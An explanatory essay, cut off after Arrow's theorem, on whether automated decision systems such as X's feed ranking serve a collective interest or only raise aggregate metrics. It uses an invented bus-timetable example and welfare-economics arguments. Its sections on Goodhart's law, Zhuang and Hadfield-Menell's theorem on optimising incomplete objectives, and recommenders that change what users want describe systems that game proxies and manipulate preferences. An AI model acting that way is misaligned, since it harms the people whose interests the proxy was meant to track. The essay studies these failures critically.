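# Whether automated decision systems can pursue a collective interest or only aggregate metrics

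## The question and the parts of an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles decisions about many people by applying a rule or a trained model to data about them. Such systems rank posts on social media, match donated organs to patients, draw up school timetables and answer questions from the public. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) covers both software that decides alone and software that recommends decisions to a human. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues point out in it that one set of rules applies to everybody affected, so a small error in the data or the algorithm can affect a large part of a population.

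The organisations that run these systems often describe them as serving people. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it builds its chatbot to help users "thrive", and that it cares more about whether they do what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a broader range of tasks.

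To conclude from growing use that a system serves people, one has to assume that people come back because it helps them, and that what helps them at the moment is good for them. To conclude that it serves the public, one must also assume that what is good for each user separately is good for the population, including people who never use the system. This last assumption raises the question of whether a system built to raise a number computed over individual records can serve an interest that a population shares, and which choices of design and control would change the answer.

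### How engineers build such a system

The feed of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code. The process starts with records about individuals. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, the system fetches what a user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts they follow. Somebody decided to log these things and not others. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) regard the choice of what data to collect, and how, as a decision about values in its own right. A bus company's log of boardings, for instance, omits people who gave up waiting at the stop.

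Next the system assembles a pool of options. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X released in 2025 and put the pool at about 1,700 posts per timeline, from both accounts the user follows and accounts the user does not. Engineers choose the sources of this pool, and a post outside it cannot appear however well it would have scored.

A model then produces a forecast for each person and each option. Engineers fit the model to the logged behaviour of many users, so the forecast for one person depends partly on what others did. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) sets out a classical version, in which the model represents each user by a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item by a list $q_i$, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The predicted score is their inner product, $p_u \cdot q_i$, which is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry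 and adding up the results. X now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to estimate the probability of fifteen different reactions to a post, including liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. People choose which reactions to forecast at this step, and X's list does not include whether the reader came away better informed.

The objective function, the formula that scores possible decisions and that the system is built to maximise or minimise, combines these forecasts. In X's case it is a weighted sum:

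$$S(i,a) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(i,a)$$

Here $p_k(i,a)$ is the predicted probability that person $i$ will react to post $a$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reaction. Likes and replies have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform about how much each reaction is worth. Engineers can check a forecast against what users later did, but they can test a weight only against another metric, which somebody must also choose.

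The weights can change which post ranks higher even when the forecasts stay the same. In the 2023 code a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. Li and Gao report that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose the model gives one invented post a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Under the older weights the first post scores higher, by 0.32 to about 0.27. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the second scores higher, by 0.225 to 0.15. Platforms tend to adjust such weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022),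 written by a group that includes practitioners from large platforms, reports that product teams typically choose the metrics.

Most ranking formulas contain more than predicted reactions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes a core of engagement predictions from a full formula that also estimates, for example, whether an item is clickbait or low-quality news, and it quotes a remark by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". But an estimate that a post is clickbait still describes a single item, so it adds an input to the score but no information about the users as a group.

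Constraints exclude options regardless of their score. X removes posts from authors the user has blocked, posts with words the user has muted and, after the ranking, posts with spam or gore. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (2022) describes the general problem as predicting the utility of every item to every user, then maximising it subject to limits, such as how much exposure each topic area receives. A constraint can also refer to welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) models a system that discards activities whose expected welfare for the user falls below a threshold, which somebody has to set, and keeps the rest in order of engagement. Under the model's assumptions, raising the threshold first increases expected welfare and then reduces it, presumably because a very strict filter leaves little to recommend.

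Weights and constraints express different judgments. A weight sets the rate at which one signal can be traded for another, so enough likes can always make up for a missing reply. Constraints allow no such trade, so a post from a blocked author stays excluded no matter how many likes it is predicted to get.

The decision itself is nearly mechanical. X sorts the posts by score and takes the top ones, and each user gets a separate list. Many other decisions have to be the same for everyone. A town has one bus timetable, so software that picks it must combine scores across people as well as across reactions, for instance by choosing the option $a$ with the largest total $\sum_i S(i,a)$. The operator chooses whether to add the scores, whether to count everybody equally, and whether an official may refuse the result.

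Finally, the system records what people do with the decision and uses that record in the next round. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) represents this step as the number of times a user has liked a kind of content divided by the number of times the system has recommended it to that user. The model sets this ratio to zero for content the user has never been shown. It does so for convenience, to avoid dividing by zero, but the choice illustrates a real difficulty, since options the system passes over generate no evidence in their favour. Engineers can decide to try some of them anyway. They also decide how far back the record goes and which version of the system to keep, and they use graphs of rising use to make this last decision. Stray and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a team tests a change on a small group of users and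 watches the metrics. If one metric improves while another drops, the team negotiates inside the company over whether the gain justifies the loss.

### From a count to an interest

A metric is a quantity that is recorded and can be counted, such as clicks, boardings or minutes of use. A proxy is a metric that stands in for something that matters but that nobody measures directly. The same metric can be an exact measure for one purpose and a proxy for another. Boardings, for example, are an exact count of how many times passengers got on a company's buses, but only a proxy for how much good the service does. Stray and colleagues think that most metrics in recommender systems are proxies, and they define engagement as behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else.

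An aggregate is one value or ranking computed from many individual values or rankings, such as a sum, an average or a vote count. Automated decision systems usually aggregate twice. The weighted sum in X's formula combines the predicted reactions of a single viewer, and a company's usage report then adds up the behaviour of all its users. The second step also applies weights, although nobody may have written them down. In a total of minutes, someone who spends three hours a day on a service counts eighteen times as much as someone who spends ten minutes.

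A preference is what a person would choose or rank higher, while an interest is what is good for that person, whether or not they prefer it. The two often coincide, since people tend to know a fair amount about their own lives, but they can differ for ordinary reasons. A commuter may prefer her usual bus to a new route that would suit her better in every way she cares about, because she has never looked at the new timetable. Her boardings are evidence of what she chose, but weaker evidence of what she would choose if she knew the alternatives, and weaker still of what is good for her.

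"Collective interest" is an umbrella term for what is good for a population as a whole, rather than for one person at a time. Philosophers dispute what it consists in. Some think it is simply an aggregate of individual interests, so the only difficulties are measuring those interests and adding them up. Others think no sum of individual interests is equivalent to it.

### Three claims that people run together

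When an operator says that its system serves the public, it may mean that the system's decisions have good results for the population, whether or not anyone intended them. A bus company interested only in fare revenue might run an excellent service in a town where the profitable routes are also the ones most people need. One can test the claim by comparing how well off people are under the system with how well off they would be under some alternative.

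It may instead be a claim about design, that the people who built the system chose its data, objective function and constraints to serve an interest the population shares. Results alone cannot prove or refute this claim. The bus company shows that good results are not proof, and a council that designed a timetable for the whole town in good faith could still get bad results if it relied on a travel survey that was ten years out of date. The evidence lies in the design and in the reasons people gave for it, and outsiders often see only part of either. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen points at which X's running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the 2025 release. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the larger release of August 2026 includes the parameters that weight the ranking signals.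 X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post could break the rules, and said that publishing them would help people evade those rules.

The third possible claim, which is much stronger, is that the system itself has the shared interest as an aim. An architect designs a fire door to protect everyone in a building, and in a fire it does protect them, yet nobody thinks the door is trying to. Showing that a system was designed to serve a shared interest and succeeds is therefore not enough to establish this claim, which also needs an argument about what having an aim involves.

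A rising metric supports at most the claim about results, and only as far as the metric is a good proxy for what is good for the population. So even on its weakest reading, the operator's statement means something different from what the engineers' graph shows.

### A town chooses a bus timetable

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A town of 100 people will use software to choose one bus timetable for everybody. The residents fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10 with different travel needs. The options are three new timetables, A, B and C, and the present one, D.

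| Timetable | Benefit to each person in the group of 60 | Benefit to each person in the group of 30 | Benefit to each person in the group of 10 | Daily boardings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1,000 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1,200 |
| D (present) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 800 |

The benefit figures represent interests, meaning how good each timetable is for a person in that group, regardless of how that person would vote. Using them requires assuming that benefit comes in units and that one unit means the same for a member of any group. Both assumptions can be challenged. No real operator has such figures, but operators do have those in the last column. Timetable C makes people change buses, so the counter at the door records each of their journeys twice.

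The town could instruct the software to maximise boardings. If it somehow obtained the benefit figures, it could have the software choose the timetable with the highest total benefit, or reject any timetable that leaves some group worse off than under D. It could also ignore both kinds of number and hold a vote. A programmer could write any of these rules in a few lines, but the rules do not all select the same timetable.

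## How a metric differs from what people want

An operator who knows only the boardings would choose timetable C for the town, because it produces 1,200 a day, but C does not rank first on either measure of benefit to residents. A has the highest total benefit across all 100 residents, at 720, compared with 710 for C, 600 for B and 500 for D. The group that does worst is best off under B, where its members get 6 each, compared with 2 under C and nothing under A.

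If the residents want exactly what is good for them, the figures measure their wants as well as their interests. Software that maximises boardings then does not maximise even the sum of those wants. It comes close here, and an operator could fairly reply that 710 out of 720 is good enough.

The operator could also count journeys instead of boardings. If every journey under C involves one change of bus, 1,200 boardings are only 600 journeys, fewer than the town makes today. Counting journeys would select B, assuming nobody changes buses under the other timetables. But this more accurate count still doesn't measure how much each journey is worth to the person making it, and it moves the choice further from the highest total, since B's total benefit is 120 lower than A's.

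### Behaviour as evidence of what people want

Inferring what people want from what they do requires a theory of how wants produce behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) compares this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew needs physics to convert the delay into a distance. Engineers tend to skip the equivalent step with clicks because clicks look like a direct record of what people want. The paper defines an inversion problem as one where the goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not record and that somebody has to infer.

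One illustration is a "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that Doritos disappear quickly and orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts his eating very well, and he ends up eating far more than he wants to. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because it would only show that the predictions were accurate.

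Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a model of the same problem on a media platform. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any failure must come from misreading behaviour rather than from the profit motive. Each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", and the model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's actual ones. After each item there is a probability $p$ that system 1 carries the user straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability $1-q$ after any item. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. These assumptions imply that

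$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{Wp}{1-p}$$

on average. The term $p/(1-p)$ is the number of items the user views after system 2 has had enough. The table works this out for invented numbers, with $\bar{v}=2$ and $W=1$.

| Version of the platform | $p$ | $q$ | Items viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
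| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | −4 |

The second and third versions raise engagement by the same amount, but the second cuts the value of a visit by three quarters while the third nearly doubles it. In the last version, system 2, which also decides whether to open the app, stays away, much as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's pantry owner might unplug the pantry. Counting return visits would reveal the problem in the last version but not in the second, where users keep coming back because a visit worth 1 is still better than no visit. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, which has the same weakness. Return visits suggest that a product is worth something to its users, but not that the latest change improved it.

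The model rests on an assumption about which side of the person counts. People sometimes endorse their impulses, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that everything that appeals to system 1 makes users worse off. Whether the two sides diverge on a real platform is an empirical question.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected two lists of tweets for each person: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets with the two lists mixed together, reporting, among other things, what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they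 wanted to see tweets like it.

The engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological list did, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) overall and 0.75 among political tweets. It also selected more partisan tweets and more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about their opponents afterwards, by 0.17 standard deviations.

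Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement list, rating them 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological one. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so for political content the behavioural measure conflicts with stated preference. The differences in stated preference are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The result is evidence against the assumption that engagement tracks what people want across all kinds of content, but it does not support the popular view that engagement ranking fills feeds with things nobody wants to see.

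### What happens to a proxy under pressure

A proxy can be a decent guide to its target until somebody starts to maximise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. The general claim, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control, is now usually called Goodhart's law.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best public evidence that metrics differ from what people want in content ranking. It combines leaked and published company results with the experience of 18 workshop participants, including staff from seven large platforms. One internal Facebook analysis looked at posts that users had rated as good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, "good" ratings were rarer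 than average and "bad" ones more common.

Other people also adapt to the metric. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for particular identities, such as African Americans or Christians. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted high engagement. A like on such a page may still be sincere, but the administrators run the page because likes earn them money.

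In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem that does not assume such opportunists. Their model describes the world by a set of attributes, and a person's utility rises with every one of them. The system's objective rises with only some of these attributes and omits the rest. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so raising some attributes can require lowering others. The theorem states that if the system keeps raising its objective and the world settles into some final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it without lowering its score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's overall utility becomes arbitrarily low.

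Suppose the bus company has 100 driver-hours a day to divide between the main road and the outlying streets. Say the benefit to the town is $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{s}$, where $m$ is the hours on the main road and $s$ the hours on the streets, and the company's metric covers only the main road. If the company starts with 20 hours on the main road and 80 on the streets, the benefit is 13.4. Moving hours to the main road raises the benefit to 14.1 at an even split, then lowers it to 10 when the streets have no buses. In a trial that stopped before the even split, the metric and the benefit would have risen together.

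How far this applies to real systems depends on whether they meet the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that omitted attributes compete with the counted ones. If an omitted attribute instead increases with a counted one, as a driver's familiarity with a route might increase with running it more often, optimizing the metric need not reduce it. Real operators also face constraints, such as safety law, that stop them from driving everything else to its minimum. They can also revise an objective when they notice its effects, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can lead to better outcomes. The theorem is best read as a warning about continuing to optimize a fixed, incomplete objective, since it does not estimate how much damage a particular metric has done.

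### When the system changes what people want

The bus company's metric was wrong about a town whose wants stayed the same, but wants can also change in response to the timetable. People may move house or take jobs to suit timetable C, and after five years the boardings will be stronger evidence for C than they were at the start, partly because the town has adapted to the operator's first choice.

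Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had not, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

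Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11. Users also became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political attitudes.

The accounts people followed suggest why. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, while those who moved off it kept following the accounts they had already added. Gauthier and colleagues found that, after the experiment, the chronological feed would show 60% more posts by conservative accounts to people who had been switched to the algorithm than to people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A chronological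 feed is supposed to reflect only the user's own choices of whom to follow, but the ranking had influenced those choices, which X also uses in its later forecasts.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain some of the asymmetry. The pattern held when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the groups on age, education and similar traits, but they do not claim to have excluded differences in personality. Second, a want acquired through exposure is not necessarily a bad one, since most people discover music they love because somebody else played it.

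A system that can change what people want can raise a score based on their wants either by finding out what those are or by leading people to want what it already supplies. Metrics taken afterward do not distinguish the two. An experiment that did would need a record of what people wanted beforehand and some view about which changes they would endorse. Milli and colleagues point out that their chronological baseline has this weakness, since Twitter's ranking had presumably influenced whom their participants followed.

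### Would better metrics solve the problem?

One could reply that this shows only that clicks are a poor metric. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 roadmap for recommender design contrasts algorithms that maximise short-term engagement with designs that deliver long-term value to users. On this view, if an operator asked people what they valued and waited long enough to see the results, the metric would come to measure what the operator says it measures.

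The short-term effect of a ranking change on engagement can be the opposite of its long-term effect. Facebook kept one random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms, which are scores for things like clickbait that are the same for every user. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, and a test of that length might well have led Facebook to drop the quality terms. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

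Surveys about single posts also help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a political post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Such surveys address the inversion problem directly because users give a considered judgment, so the platform doesn't have to infer one from reflexive behavior.

Surveys and user settings have practical limits, however. Platforms can survey only a small fraction of views, so they train models to predict the missing answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Wording also matters, and participants in the workshop had often found significant differences between asking people whether they like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. People make little use of settings that let them state their wishes directly,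 and defaults heavily affect the results. A Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn hiding on, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. It is hard to tell from these figures how many people wanted the counts hidden.

The company may also use an engagement metric to decide which survey to trust. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions put to users of a video feed in 18 countries. Users' answers about how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen improved the accuracy of forecasts of next-day return from 78% to 83%. Their answers about whether the video was worth their time did not improve it. In a 14-day trial, a ranking that used the first question raised sessions per user by 0.03%, and users reported less content and gave less negative feedback,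 so it probably improved the feed a little. But a firm that selects survey questions by how well they predict return will discard the one about worth. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

Better signals also don't reliably improve people's lives by a detectable amount. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the five alternative rankings reduced an index of polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. These experiments change the feeds of a few users while the rest of the platform stays the same, so they would miss any effect that works through what everyone else posts.

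Milli and colleagues ran a small simulation of an operator who knew exactly what each person wanted. From the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, they made a new list of the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger and partisanship than those on the engagement list, and they made readers happier. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new list contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much as before towards the other.

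Kleinberg and Mullainathan, by contrast, describe an audit in which Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users valued those posts about equally when asked directly. A survey would have corrected that bias because the users did not endorse it. Political hostility may be different, since many people apparently want to see it even on reflection. But the simulation had only twenty tweets to draw from, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so it cannot show what people would pick from a larger pool that included civil posts by opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell sharply without any increase in one-sided content. That improvement came from the researchers' judgment about what a feed should contain, which they added to the participants' answers.

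Even a perfect measure of each person's wants would measure them separately, including generous wants that concern other people. It could record that one reader enjoys an insult and another is hurt by it, but it would not show what to do about the conflict. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) makes a related point about efficiency. There are usually many outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and the question of fairness is which of them to choose.

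Even complete and accurate benefit figures only partly settle which timetable the town should choose. They rule out the present one, because B is better for every resident. They do not settle the choice between A, B and C, because each is best for one of the three groups. C is best for the group of 30, but everyone else would do better under one of the other two. An operator that totals the benefits will choose A and leave ten people with nothing. More precise measurements of what residents want will not show whether adding up the benefits was right.

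## Whether the collective interest is the sum of individual interests

The best-known defence of summing individual interests comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism. In 1789 he argued that a community is a fictitious body made up of its members, so its interest is the sum of theirs. The idea is intuitive, since a timetable that is better for a town must be better for somebody who lives there.

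A sum also reflects how much each person has at stake, which a simple vote does not. Between timetables A and C, 60 residents do better under A, by 2 units each. The other 40 do better under C, 30 of them by 3 units and ten by 2. A wins the vote by 60 to 40 but wins on total benefit by only 120 to 110. If those ten each had 4 units at stake, C would have the higher total, but A would still win the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a general result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that voting on two options maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake.

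However, Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each individual without justifying summation in particular. Someone who agrees that only individual welfare matters could instead add up the square roots of the benefits, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Philosophers call such views prioritarian. In the town, the square-root rule selects C, with 263 against 250 for A, 245 for B and 224 for D.

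### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for adding in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns decisions under risk. It takes a fixed population, a finite set of outcomes, and all the lotteries over those outcomes, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Each person has a ranking of the lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is also an overall ranking. In the version that Greaves gives, there are three premises:

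- Individual rationality: each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Overall rationality: the overall ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- Pareto: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles and have no sudden jumps as probabilities change. They also require independence, meaning that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.

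The theorem says that, given these premises, a weighted sum represents the overall ranking:

$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x), \qquad a_i > 0$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under lottery $p$, $u_i(x)$ is the utility of that outcome for person $i$, and $a_i$ is a positive weight. The utilities come from comparisons between gambles. Suppose that, for a resident in the group of 60, timetable C for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D. Then the utility of C lies 60% of the way from that of D to that of A, so if D has a utility of 5 and A has 10, C has 8.

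In the proof, the Pareto condition makes overall value depend only on the individuals' values. Expected utility theory makes a lottery's value, both for each person and overall, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. The formula for overall value must therefore be linear, so that applying it before or after averaging gives the same result.

If the town's benefit figures are utilities of this kind, the theorem rules out the square-root rule. When every resident faces a choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, the gamble is better for everyone because its expected utility is 5. But the square-root rule favours the certain 4, which scores 2 per person against an average of 1.58 for the gamble. A prioritarian who wants the overall ranking to satisfy expected utility theory must therefore sometimes choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects. This is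 the strongest argument for adding, and it doesn't depend on the premises holding perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of Pareto still produce a rule close to a weighted sum.

### What the premises require of a public decision

Overall rationality gives no weight to fairness in how a decision is made, unless the unfairness is itself bad for somebody. Suppose a council can run an evening bus to only one of two villages, and the two choices are equally good overall. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking a village. Many people think the toss is fairer because it gives both villages a chance. Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. A defender of the theorem can reply that being passed over without a chance harms the villagers, and add that harm to the description of the outcome. The reply works if the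 villagers do suffer from it, but someone who thinks the procedure is unfair even if nobody is worse off has to reject one of the theorem's premises.

Pareto also gives no weight to equality of outcomes. Suppose one coin toss gives everyone in the town either 10 or nothing, while another decides which half of the town gets 10 and which half gets nothing. Each resident has an even chance of 10 either way, so Pareto ranks the two tosses as equally good, even though the second is certain to produce an unequal outcome. Greaves notes that people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject this form of Pareto.

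Pareto is also less convincing when people agree only because their expectations conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two men both favour a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), the theorem implicitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, which excludes such cases, and it fails when people's subjective probabilities differ.

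Individual rationality requires information that operators rarely have, though it may look like the least demanding of the premises. A bus company's log does not show how residents would choose between gambles on timetables. Even a record of such choices would show their preferences, which can differ from their interests.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but doubt that it supports utilitarianism. As Weymark (2005) summarises the objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Harsanyi's conclusions require cardinal utility, meaning numbers whose differences carry information about amounts of welfare, while expected utility theory is ordinal. It guarantees that better lotteries get higher numbers, but not that a difference of 4 represents twice as much welfare as a difference of 2. If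 someone is cautious about gambles, their utilities will bunch together at the top of the scale, and it is unclear whether this is because the best outcomes are only slightly better for them or because they dislike risk.

The difference could change the town's decision. Suppose each person's welfare is the square root of the utility in the table. A still has the highest total utility, but C has the highest total welfare. If so, Harsanyi has justified adding up something other than welfare.

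Greaves replies that the utilities don't mismeasure welfare, because there was never an exact quantity to measure. People can say that one outcome is better for them than another, and perhaps that it is much better, but before decision theory nothing settled what it meant for one improvement to be exactly twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make a vague term precise, so the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Her reply is persuasive about how to define "welfare", but it does not show that attitudes to gambling are a good guide to how much the ten residents' loss should count. Somebody who doubts that they are can restate the objection without using the word "welfare".

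### Comparing one person with another

A separate difficulty is how much weight each person's utility receives in the total. Expected utility theory leaves the zero and unit of each person's scale arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling one person's utilities does not change how that person ranks the options, but it doubles their influence on the total. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales have meaning. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on the measurement of welfare, accepts this criticism and says that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

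The choice of timetable in the town depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, A leads C by 10 points out of more than 700. Raising the weight of the group of 30 by 12% is enough to select C, and counting each of the ten residents four times selects B. Positive weights can therefore select any of the three new timetables, but never D, which is worse than B for everyone. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) makes the more general point that, if people's preferences are diverse enough, any overall ranking that satisfies the axioms matches some linear combination of their utilities. Its proof needs a further step to derive equal weights.

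Some economists think that nobody can compare welfare between people. Kenneth Arrow wrote that such comparison "has no meaning". In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends it on grounds of both common sense and theory, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. This is the smallest improvement a person can notice, and it could serve as a common unit. Arrow's view is also hard to follow in practice. A council that runs a dial-a-ride service for people who cannot walk to a stop has judged that the journeys matter more to them than slightly shorter waits matter to others. But such judgments are too rough to settle a margin of 10 points in 700.

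### The separateness of persons

Even if the measurements were complete and comparable, John Rawls's objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) would still apply. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society and so does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Under timetable A, ten residents get nothing, and shorter journeys for sixty other people do not compensate them.

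Harsanyi had a second argument that bears on this. He asked what somebody would choose from self-interest if they had an equal chance of being any member of the society. Such a person would have an expected benefit of 7.2 under A, 7.1 under C and 6 under B, so would choose A. Rawls used a similar device, which he called the veil of ignorance, but thought that people behind it would make the worst position as good as possible. In the town that rule, known as maximin, selects B. (Rawls applied it to goods such as income and liberties rather than to welfare.)

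A utilitarian can reply that people lose under maximin too. In moving from A to B, each of the sixty residents loses 4 units, or 240 in total, while the other forty gain a total of 120. Maximin would still favor B if the sixty were sixty thousand. The utilitarian can add that the town could choose A and pay for taxis for the ten. That might well be the best policy, but maximizing the sum does not require it. If others lose as much by paying for the taxis as the ten gain from them, the total is the same either way.

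Rawls's objection shows that a total leaves out how benefits are distributed. A score of 720 could mean 7.2 for everyone or timetable A, and an operator who looks only at the total has no way to respond to the ten. The objection does not show that it is always wrong to impose a loss on a few for the sake of many, and most public services would be impossible if it were.

### When a system has only rankings

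Harsanyi's theorem needs far more information than most software has. A system that collects votes, or records which of two options people pick, learns the order of their preferences but not their strength. Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, concerns rules that turn such individual rankings into an overall ranking. It uses five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
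- Ordering: the overall ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no one person's strict preferences always decide the overall ranking.

Arrow proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five.

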